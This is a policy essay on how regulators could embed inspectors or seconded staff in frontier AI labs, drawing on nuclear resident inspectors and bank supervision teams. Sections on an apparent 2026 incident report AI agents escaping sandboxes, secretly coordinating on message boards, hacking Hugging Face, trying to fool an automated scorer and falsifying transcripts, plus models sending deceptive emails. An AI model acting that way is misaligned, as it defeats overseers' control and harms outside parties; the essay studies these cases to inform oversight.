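# Embedded and seconded staff as a way for regulators to learn what frontier AI labs know

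## What frontier labs know that regulators do not, and four ways to place people near it

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to pass laws regulating these companies, so regulators have to judge a technology that the labs understand far better than they do.

Moving people is one way to narrow that difference. A government can station its own inspectors in a company, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. It can borrow a company's engineers or lend out its own officials. It can set up an institute that tests models, or rely on outside evaluators whom the labs let in. Embedded staff work inside a company, or have standing access to its systems, but are employed by someone else.

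### What a lab knows first

Labs use their newest models for their own coding and research before selling them, and they never sell some of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how these internal versions differ from the ones customers use. Some are "helpful-only", meaning they comply with any request. Some can read the company's private code or start training runs. Regulators can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, press coverage and researchers' tests, but they have almost no such evidence about a model used only inside the company.

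The lab also knows how it trained a model, what went wrong during training and which tests came out badly. It holds the logs, including the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked for much of this when it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and to private information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not a very robust one. METR based this conclusion partly on the companies' internal safeguards, which nobody can examine by testing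 a public chatbot.

Some of what a lab knows isn't written down until somebody asks. By early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A regulator with every test score would still have lacked the deciding evidence, which was what these employees thought after working with the model.

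Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why labs withhold information: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who are given access therefore usually accept a redaction right, which lets the company remove information from their report before publication. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

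### A model that nobody meant to release

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. The company ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and in many of these runs it did not allow them to use the internet or contact one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in shared internal software. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

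In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in the shared software. OpenAI's security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the contact between agents meant. The agents had built a new board by 8 July, and by 11 July they were breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

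OpenAI later brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

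The public learned of all this from the victim. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had not realised their models had got out a second time until Hugging Face went public. Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had also hacked outside companies during tests, and Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that those attacks also went unnoticed at first.

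Reporting rules would have caught little of this in time. Kwon and Casper surveyed the rules as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 requires public transparency reports when a model is released, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. The law also requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Sixty days passed between the first note and the first break-in, so the whole sequence could have fitted between two summaries. Even a summary written at the end of June could have contained only what its writers knew. Incident reports are due within 15 days in most cases, but only after something has gone wrong. In the European Union, developers must provide the detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Regulators can sometimes demand more, but Kwon and Casper point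 out that an official has to know a system exists before asking for documents about it.

An inspector in the building might not have stopped the attack. OpenAI's own employees saw the signs in May, but the warning was not passed on far enough. An outsider would be a second person who might raise the alarm, with a different employer and different ideas about what is worth raising. An outsider can also ask routine questions. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' chains of thought, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Somebody who asked in June which tests ran without monitoring would have found this gap without foreseeing anything about message boards.

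### Supervision, and when it is worth the cost

This closer kind of oversight is called supervision. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it by two elements. The first is information gathering. Public servants can see a company's non-public information outside any formal investigation by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings, interviewing employees at all levels and asking for more data. The second is the discretion to decide when and how to step in. A supervisor might offer informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a launch or escalate to a penalty. Wills takes the model from banking, and would have the law bar developers from the largest training runs unless they submit to supervision.

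Officials need information to make good decisions and enough discretion to act on them. Because this combination gives individual officials a lot of power, Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supports supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

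Supervision applies to a company, whereas much AI policy applies to models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover the large developer itself. The Hugging Face case supports their argument, since a rule about released models would not have applied to it.

The most intensive version, in which dedicated staff watch a single company continuously, is expensive and rare, though nuclear power and the largest banks have it. One argument for extending it to AI rests on five conditions that those two industries share: companies can game fixed reporting rules, they are hard to understand from outside, their safety can deteriorate quickly, accidents do great damage, and there are few companies to watch. A known weakness of this kind of argument is that nuclear power may have its inspectors because reactor accidents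 frighten voters, not because anyone weighed the costs and benefits. AI also meets some of the five conditions better than others.

Developers could game the present rules because, as Kwon and Casper note, they largely decide for themselves which changes to a model are big enough to report. Unlike a bank's products, an AI model can also game the test itself. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Inspectors would ask to read agents' transcripts, but in roughly 7 per cent of those that METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, all on a small scale.

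The fit is very good on complexity. METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI's understanding of the incident was still changing while the team worked. Dedicated staff who already knew the company's systems would have been better prepared, but they too would have needed AI agents to read for them.

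Three days passed between the new message board and the attack, so a supervisor who met the security team every week could have missed the whole thing. That speed is a reason for continuous oversight, but in AI "continuous" probably has to include a view of the lab's own monitoring systems, or at least of what those systems cover.

The argument assumes that the stakes are comparable to those of a banking collapse or a nuclear accident. Reasonable people disagree about this condition more than any other. Wills concedes that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, and METR's pilot found nothing worse than the potential for small rogue deployments. OpenAI, though, calls the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Anyone who thinks the danger stops at incidents of that size will find teams of resident officials hard to justify.

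The number of companies is the easiest condition to meet for now. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and eight bank holding companies under the fullest form of Federal Reserve supervision, while perhaps three to six companies are at the frontier of AI. METR's pilot covered four of these companies in a month. But the number may grow, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own soon.

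AI also differs from nuclear power and banking, as the argument's proponents admit, in having no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will suffer damage, and banks have standard measures of how much they might lose. Proponents see the lack of a measure as another reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That seems partly right, since rules written around a bad measure would be worse than flexible supervision. But an inspector without an agreed measure has to rely on the judgement of the people being inspected, as anyone reading Anthropic's staff survey would have had to do.

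### Four arrangements

The first arrangement is the resident inspector, a regulator's employee stationed permanently at the site they inspect. Nuclear power is the standard example. Bank supervisors do similar work, though people disagree about whether they need to be based inside the bank.

Secondment is a temporary loan of an employee to another organisation, with a right or expectation of return. A lab's engineer may spend a year in a ministry that needs their skills, or an official may spend a year at a lab to learn how it works. Secondees learn by doing the host's work, and usually have no mandate to inspect anything.

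An evaluation institute is a government body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff mostly test models from their own offices. For anything unreleased, they depend on an access agreement, a contract or memorandum that sets out what an outside body may see or test at a lab and on what terms. Such testing can produce important findings. In August 2026, the UK institute reported that models under test had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

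An independent evaluator is a non-government organisation, separate from the lab, that assesses its models or safety practices. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members also received company equipment and workspace. How much an evaluator learns depends heavily on the terms of its access. That same month Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published a METR assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they had agreed to under older terms. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

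| Arrangement | Employer | Who pays | What they can see | Whom they report to | Can they stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State inspector in the company | The regulator | The state, often out of fees on the industry | Whatever the law lets them demand, including documents, meetings and staff | The regulator | Yes, as far as the law gives the regulator that power |
| Seconded staff | Usually the home organisation | Home organisation or host, by agreement | What their work for the host requires | The host's managers during the loan | Not in their own right; at a regulator they may help to use its powers |
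| Government evaluation institute | The government | Taxpayers | Released models, plus what the lab provides under an access agreement | The government and usually the lab; sometimes the public | No |
| Independent evaluator inside the lab | A nonprofit or private firm | Varies; METR takes no payment from labs for such assessments, but accepts free use of their models | What the lab agrees to show, up to what an employee sees | Their own organisation, the lab and, after redaction, the public | No |

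Only the state inspector can be a supervisor by Wills's definition, because only the inspector's access comes with authority to act. Institutes and independent evaluators have to persuade, or publish and hope that somebody else acts. They also depend on the lab's consent, which it can withdraw. In METR's pilot, any of the four companies could have dropped out silently until it approved the use of its private information. Yet independent evaluators read the transcripts in OpenAI's offices that summer, so the arrangement with the least power has already given outsiders access to material that reporting laws do not reach.

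Regulatory capture occurs when oversight comes to serve the overseen company's interest over the public's. It can happen through money and careers, or through gradual adoption of the company's outlook. The close contact that makes embedded staff well informed also makes capture easier. The career side of the problem is called the revolving door, the movement of staff between an overseeing body and the companies it oversees. A common protection is a cooling-off period after a person leaves a post, during which they may not take a connected post or may not work on matters that concern the old one.

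## Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees civilian reactors in the United States, keeps at least two of its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors work there full time and usually live nearby.

*NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum 2014) traces resident inspection to a trial that ran from June 1974 to October 1976. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the trial by posting inspectors to plants. The commissioners adopted the idea in 1977, and 20 inspectors took up posts in 1978. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the NRC sped up the programme, and by 1981 it had residents at every operating plant. The accident therefore only partly explains the programme, because the NRC had already decided to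 use resident inspectors.

According to the NRC, the programme was meant to help it learn more about the condition of each plant, check independently on the plant's staff and equipment, and respond better to emergencies. The agency now has about 150 residents, a few of them at fuel factories and construction sites.

### From the control room log to a shutdown order

The NRC's *IRRS United States 2010 Question and Response Report* (2010), a set of answers to international reviewers, says that federal rules require plant owners to give NRC staff "unfettered access". Resident inspectors do not announce their daily inspections, although inspectors visiting from the NRC's regional offices normally do. Residents are also expected to do at least 50 hours of inspection between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

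On an ordinary day a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' log, walks through parts of the plant and watches a test or a repair. Residents also take safety complaints from employees and read the company's list of every problem its staff have found, which can grow by thousands of entries a year. They watch the company's tests and examine the results rather than taking their own measurements, because the NRC runs no tests independently of the operator.

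Much of this work belongs to the baseline programme, the minimum inspection every plant receives however well it performs. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2024) sets out about 33 procedures per plant per year. They cover seven areas, from preventing the events that start accidents to radiation protection and security. Each procedure specifies how many samples to inspect, such as pumps to examine or drills to watch, and inspectors pick the ones that matter most to accident risk.

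In 2010 the NRC usually assigned two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Baseline inspection and routine monitoring together took about 2,600 hours a year at a one-reactor site, 2,900 at a two-reactor site and 3,400 at a three-reactor site. The reactor at a one-reactor site therefore got more than twice as many hours as each reactor at a three-reactor site.

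When inspectors find that a company has fallen short, they decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, the NRC grades it by how much it adds to risk, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. The senior resident and a regional supervisor make the first assessment. A risk analyst reviews anything that looks serious, and a panel of managers agrees on the grade before the company hears it.

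The company can usually correct a green finding without a formal reply. A white finding brings a further inspection, in which the NRC checks the company's explanation of what went wrong. A red finding, or several yellow ones, brings an inspection by a large team from several disciplines. Figures the company reports itself, such as its coolant leakage rate, can trigger the same responses. For 2025, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the best performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

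The NRC can impose fines or order a reactor to shut down. Officials senior to the resident make those decisions, while the resident raises problems with the plant's operators and reports them to NRC managers.

### Generalists and the specialists behind them

Residents carry out most of the baseline inspections, but in 2010 the NRC still left about a dozen subjects to regional specialists. These included the design of safety systems, radiation protection, emergency planning and security. A resident is a generalist who knows one plant well, and can notice that a filter keeps clogging but may need a corrosion engineer to explain why it matters.

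The best evidence for the value of daily presence comes from a review of ten years of findings in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Inspectors had made 972 findings about how companies identify and fix their own problems, of which only 12 were graded white. Residents and regional inspectors found all 12 in the course of other work, while the specialist team that visited every two years for this purpose found none of them. This comparison favours people who are there all the time, and 12 is a small number. Comparing plants with and without residents would be more useful, but every plant has had them since 1981.

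Resident inspectors do not always get the specialist help they need. In a 2014 survey by the NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, only 52 per cent felt they got timely, high-quality technical support with regulatory questions, and one in five could not easily find the right person at headquarters to ask. Most were happier with their training and with being left at their sites, but 19 per cent thought the agency did not properly consider expertise when assigning people. Lochbaum, who once taught at the NRC's training centre, remembers a recruit who excelled in the course on one type of reactor but was then posted to a plant with the other type. The NRC accepted the criticism about support, and Lochbaum (2015), in *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line*, credits it with acting before the problem grew.

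Keeping residents is also difficult. In 2010 the NRC reported that higher turnover had left it with less experienced inspectors. It now offers residents a special pay scale and extra money for relocating and staying, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Even so, seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025, which the NRC described as an improvement on earlier years.

### Davis-Besse

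In early 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor when the nozzle tipped to one side. On 5 March they found that the steel beside it, which should have been more than six inches thick, had corroded away. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through the lid to a thin stainless-steel lining. The lining had been holding in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water, which it was not designed to do.

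A slow leak had caused the damage. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. When the water escapes through a crack, it turns to steam and leaves behind the acid, which in some conditions quickly corrodes carbon steel. Tests had shown that leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly could remove about four inches of steel a year. Some people at the NRC knew about these tests, but most did not.

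From 1998, signs of a leak appeared throughout the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Boric acid clogged the air coolers, and workers cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. The company blamed a change it had made to some pipework, but after it reversed the change, the coolers needed cleaning another 11 times. Workers usually replaced the radiation monitors' filters once a month, but now they sometimes had to replace them daily. In May 1999 the filters began to collect reddish-brown dust, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak.

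The residents knew about all of this and discussed the leakage in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999. In the last report, they wrote that the source of the rust was still unknown and that the company would search for it thoroughly during the next refuelling shutdown, in spring 2000. As far as the task force could tell, the company then made only its routine checks. No NRC inspector followed up on the promised search.

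At the start of that shutdown, the senior resident learned that workers had found boric acid on the lid itself. He did not inspect it or tell his supervisor. He later recalled white crystals and no sign of a large quantity, but he was not certain which company report he had read. One from the time, with photographs attached, described red-brown deposits and estimated them at 15 gallons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later published a photograph of the rust and acid in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004). The caption identifies it as what the resident was shown during the shutdown.

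He had reasons to trust the company. The year before, after acid corroded fasteners on a valve, he had inspected the company's programme for controlling such corrosion and thought well of it. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion.

Working out what was happening required putting three facts together. The plant had been leaking for years from a source that nobody could find. Carbon steel was rusting somewhere in the building. Acid had also turned up on the lid at three refuelling shutdowns in a row, and the company's explanation did not hold up. The NRC task force concluded that the residents knew most, if not all, of this by spring 2000.

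The residents' superiors had much of the same information. The residents' supervisor noted the symptoms in a daily logbook for about three years and said he normally raised such matters at the regional office's morning meeting, but most senior managers there could not recall hearing about them. Regional staff told the task force that the leak had been below the legal limit and that the company's explanations had seemed plausible. They also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and three other plants in the region were in long shutdowns that needed their attention. For about a year from November 1998, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. It received 1,422 hours of inspection in 1999, compared with a regional average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites.

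Specialists did not make up for this. During the shutdowns of 1998 and 2000, visiting inspectors watched tests on or near the lid and reported nothing unusual about acid. A team that came in 2001 to review how the company fixed its problems chose its cases from brief summaries and passed over the one about the lid. The NRC's procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes was optional. Inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use.

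The company made matters worse by giving the NRC inaccurate and incomplete information. In April 2001 it told an NRC commissioner that it had cleaned and inspected the lid, though it had only partly cleaned it. Later that year it disclosed that some deposits remained, but not how much there was or what colour. It gave NRC staff still pictures of clean nozzles and withheld the video that showed the rest.

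The NRC had one more chance to catch the problem after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. The agency asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001, but Davis-Besse wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor by 31 December, noting that nobody could verify the company's estimate of the risk without inspecting the nozzles. After the company sent more information, the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002 with some extra precautions. A few NRC staff disagreed. The agency did not set out its analysis in the letter approving the delay, and it did not account for the possibility that acid was corroding the lid.

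More access would have made little difference at Davis-Besse, because the resident inspectors already had the evidence. The NRC had too few people, too little training and nobody whose job was to connect the symptoms. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

### Fewer hours from 2026

The NRC's oversight of Davis-Besse failed partly because the plant's good record led the agency to pay it less attention. In 2026 the NRC reduced inspection at every plant, largely because the industry as a whole now has a good record. A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order had directed the agency to reduce the burden on companies.

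The staff proposed cutting the baseline programme at a typical site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. (It had been about 2,165 hours in 2000.) The commissioners approved the plan in March, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), but cut engineering inspection much further. Specialists had been spending an average of 280 hours a year on it at each site. The staff proposed 175 hours a year, but the commissioners chose 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. In April they approved changes that roughly halve security inspection, according to the NRC.

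Each plant keeps its two residents, who will take over some of the specialists' work. The commissioners ordered new training for this. But the staff expect the regional offices to have fewer inspectors to lend, so residents will cover more subjects with less help, which is worrying after Davis-Besse.

The NRC is also changing what counts as a finding. Under the new rules, a problem will generally be classed as minor unless it has had an actual effect, such as putting safety equipment out of action. Inspectors will no longer write up many problems that might only cause trouble later, although companies must still fix them. The staff's paper records an internal objection to this change, and the signatory for Region III, the office responsible for Davis-Besse, did not concur with the paper. The staff also recommended spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion.

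The NRC staff have evidence to support reducing inspections. Since 2000, events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60 per cent, and emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved. The staff attribute this partly to better equipment and maintenance. But the plants achieved these results under the old level of inspection, so the figures cannot show how they will perform with much less. The staff also warned that inspectors might miss hidden faults and notice declining performance later. They plan to assess the effects by December 2028, and the commissioners have kept the option of restoring inspections if safety gets worse.

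### A licence to check against

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant can compare the plant with a written standard. Before a reactor can operate, its owner must submit a detailed analysis of the design and the limits on its operation, and the NRC must approve a set of technical specifications. The owner may then run the plant within those specifications without asking permission, but needs approval to change them. An inspector who finds a safety pump out of service can look up in the specifications what has to happen next.

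The specifications at Davis-Besse covered the fault the plant had. Any leak through the wall of the reactor's cooling system required the plant to stop producing power within six hours and be in cold shutdown within the next 30. If the senior resident had confirmed the source of the water, he would not have had to convince anybody that the leak was dangerous.

Frontier AI has nothing like this. No regulator approves a model's design before a lab trains it, and the lab may replace the model within months. An inspector at OpenAI in May 2026 who had read the first note that one agent left for others would have had no specification to apply, and would have had to argue that the note mattered against engineers who knew the system better. Grading findings would be just as hard, because without an agreed measure of whether a model is safe, a "white" or "red" finding would be mostly a matter of opinion.

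Agreed limits can also mislead. In the later years, total unexplained leakage at Davis-Besse was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute. Regional staff were reassured because this was well under the limit of one gallon, but the lack of an explanation was itself a warning. An AI inspector could act on a similar warning without an agreed measure of safety, by insisting that the lab find the cause of strange behaviour before continuing its work.

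Several parts of the inspector's routine would transfer easily to AI labs: unannounced visits, night shifts, a private way for employees to raise concerns, and daily reading of the company's own list of problems. The daily reading may be the most useful. At OpenAI, an outsider who read a shared list every day would have had a chance to connect the agents' messages in May with the outage in July. But the lab would have to keep such a list and record small oddities in it. Nuclear operators do this because their regulator requires them to correct faults promptly.

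The practice of relying on the company's tests would transfer less well to AI labs. Davis-Besse's managers could choose which pictures to show the NRC, and a lab's AI agents can falsify records without the managers knowing. An AI regulator would probably need to run some tests itself.

Two residents at each of six labs would be only 12 people, but the regulator would also need specialists to support them in training methods, computer security and the monitoring of agents. These specialists may be harder to find than the residents, since the labs also want to hire them. The NRC can share its specialists among 54 plants, and a resident can stay at one plant for up to seven years while the reactor hardly changes. At an AI lab, much of what a resident learned in the first year could be out of date by the second.

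## Supervision teams assigned to large banks

Bank supervisors have less to check against than nuclear inspectors do. Banks must hold minimum amounts of capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets they can quickly turn into cash). But Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that these are only stand-ins for the risk that the bank will fail, which nobody can measure directly. Congress has never specified how safe a bank should be. US supervisors have to judge for themselves whether a bank's practices are "unsafe or unsound", even when those practices break no rule.

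### A year with one bank

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks. Its regional bank in New York oversees most of the largest ones. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), written by New York Fed staff, describes how the New York Fed did this in 2014. Each of the largest firms had its own team of the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, 12 on average. Specialists in particular risks added about nine more, so roughly 20 people watched a typical firm.

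The head of the team dealt with the firm's chief executive and board. Other members analysed its finances, followed its main businesses or studied how it was run. Specialists covered subjects such as lending, trading and the firm's mathematical models, and reported to both the team's head and their own department. Before 2011, these specialists moved from bank to bank on short projects. After the financial crisis the New York Fed reorganised, and the share of specialists who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one firm rose from under 5 per cent to more than 30 per cent. A similar change would have helped the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, who needed somebody who understood corrosion.

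The team starts each year with a list of the main risks facing the firm and uses it to write a supervision plan, which the firm does not see. For the largest firms, a committee of senior Fed officials sets the final priorities and reviews them twice a year. The plan is supposed to leave some time for surprises.

The team spends much of its time on what the Fed calls continuous monitoring. It can ask for any report the firm produces, and it receives some daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. It can also use the firm's internal reporting systems. The most useful reports are often those the firm writes for its own managers and directors, because they show what the people making decisions knew. The team can't read everything, so it mostly looks for changes.

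The team also holds regular meetings, some with an agenda and some without. Team members often ask several managers the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They also ask how managers reached a decision. One example from Eisenbach and colleagues is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

When something looks wrong, the team may ask for special data, check individual transactions or open a formal examination, which involves a letter to the firm, a memo setting out the questions, a closing meeting and a written report. Teams often prefer a less formal investigation because they can start it sooner. About half of their work compares several firms at once, which shows supervisors when one firm's practices are unusual. In 2016, for example, the Fed's annual review of whether large firms had enough capital covered 33 of them.

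If the team finds a weakness, it usually sends the firm a "matter requiring attention", a confidential letter that describes the problem and demands that it be fixed by a deadline. The New York Fed issued about 1,340 of these to the largest firms between January 2011 and November 2014, along with about 160 more urgent ones. It took only about 20 formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, which have legal force. The ordinary demands that firms resolved took them an average of 1.4 years. About half were still open at the end of the period, after an average of 1.7 years. At that pace, an AI lab might replace a model several times before resolving a demand about it.

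Once a year the team proposes a rating for the firm, and other Fed staff and the senior committee review it. In 2014, ratings ran from 1 (best) to 5, and a firm with a poor rating could have trouble getting approval for a merger or new branches. Since 2019 the Fed has judged the largest firms' capital, liquidity and governance separately, without giving numerical ratings.

When the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, it assigned each one a joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and national authorities. The team's coordinator works for the ECB and usually comes from a different country than the bank. The team monitors the bank year-round, while a separate group with its own head carries out the long inspections at the bank's offices. These inspectors have not grown used to the bank, but they also know it less well. Governments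 that oversee the same AI lab could use joint teams to share scarce specialists. However, euro area countries first agreed that the ECB's decisions would bind their banks, and no such agreement exists for AI.

### What examiners find out

The Fed spent $1.84 billion on supervision in 2019. That expense would be hard to justify if its examiners only repeated what anyone could learn from a bank's published accounts.

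In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Fed's confidential ratings of 2,593 US bank holding companies, from 25,245 examinations between 2005 and 2023. They built a statistical model that predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its financial statements and, if it was publicly traded, its stock market performance. The model explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in ratings. Examiners' ratings differed from its predictions by an average of 0.22 of a grade.

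If these gaps reflect private knowledge, they should be larger where the public knows less. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that they were about a fifth smaller at publicly traded companies, which must disclose more and which investors study closely. The ratings also seemed to affect what banks did. After a rating one grade tougher than the model predicted, a company's assets shrank by 5.9 per cent and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

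But some of the gap between examiners' ratings and the model's predictions reflects temperament rather than knowledge. An examiner whose ratings were a full grade tougher than predicted at other banks tended to be about a quarter of a grade tougher than predicted at the next one. Ratings were also most lenient, compared with the predictions, during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which is hard to attribute to superior insight. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that the gaps still predicted banks' behaviour after they allowed for each examiner's habits, but a bank might shrink after a bad rating because the rating restricts it, whether or not the examiner was right.

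Bank failures are a better test because they show whether the examiners' worries were justified. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, studied more than 200,000 examinations of around 10,000 US commercial banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of these banks failed. In the last year before failure, 70 per cent of the failing banks' ratings were 5, the worst score, and only 7 per cent were 1 or 2. A model based on the ratings could identify about three-quarters of the banks that would fail within a year, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the others. Examiners also visited more often as a bank got weaker, about every 177 days in its final year compared with an average of 415 days for all banks.

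These results are impressive, but they somewhat overstate how well examiners foresee failure. Supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank, so a rating of 5 is partly a prediction of their own decision. Correia and colleagues found that, more than a year ahead, simple measures an outsider could calculate from the banks' financial statements predicted failure better than the ratings did.

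The same study has stronger evidence that examiners learn things outsiders can't. Banks file public quarterly accounts and sometimes correct them later. Correia and colleagues found that corrections jumped just after an examination. Among banks within a year of failure, 30 per cent revised the value of their owners' capital down in the quarter after an examination, and only 2 per cent revised it up. Corrections after examinations could account for up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

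To test whether banks were planning these corrections anyway, the researchers studied banks that federal and state examiners visited in turn on a fixed schedule. Corrections were more common after visits by federal examiners, whom earlier research had found to be stricter. At least some banks therefore changed their accounts because of what the examiner did. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an examiner who read a lab's logs and made the lab correct a published safety report.

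Correia and colleagues also compared banks that happened to get a stricter examiner early in the financial crisis with similar banks that did not. The strictly supervised banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, nearly double the usual rate, because supervisors closed banks that would otherwise have stayed open. They closed them about a year sooner and at less cost to the deposit insurance fund. But the strictly supervised banks also lent less during the crisis, when borrowers needed credit.

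Most of the banks in both studies were much smaller than the ones with dedicated teams. A frontier lab is probably closer to a giant bank in how hard it is to understand, but it is closer to a small private bank in how little it has to publish about its main risks. The Fed's examiners seemed to add the most at small private banks.

### When the examiners left

The effects of supervision became unusually easy to test in the 1980s, when a government office that supervised thrifts in several states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Thrifts take savings and mainly make home loans. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department resigned rather than move, and the 11 who stayed on were mostly junior administrators. Two field agents remained to cover almost 500 thrifts.

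The rules for thrifts had not changed, and the office had moved for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' conduct. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) could therefore compare these thrifts with others under the same rules elsewhere in the country. The thrifts that had lost their supervisors made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed. Their failures also cost more, partly because the depleted office took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

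In 1986 the national board that oversaw thrifts sent 250 staff from other regions to examine the neglected thrifts over six weeks. Kandrac and Schlusche reported in a 2017 draft of their paper that the extra risk-taking then stopped.

In a 2018 version of their paper, the two economists report that similar institutions under a different supervisor showed none of these patterns. This is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation, the regional economy, since the 1986 collapse in oil prices hurt Texas badly and a local slump should have affected those institutions too.

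This is the best evidence here that supervision changes what companies do, but it concerns an extreme case, in which nearly everybody leaves. It is less useful for judging the difference between a team of 10 and a team of 20. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) comes closer to that question. It compares banks that get more of the Fed's attention because they rank among the largest in their region with similar banks that rank lower in other regions. The banks that got more attention had lower-risk loans and steadier results, and they grew just as fast and made as much profit.

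### Does anyone need a desk in the bank?

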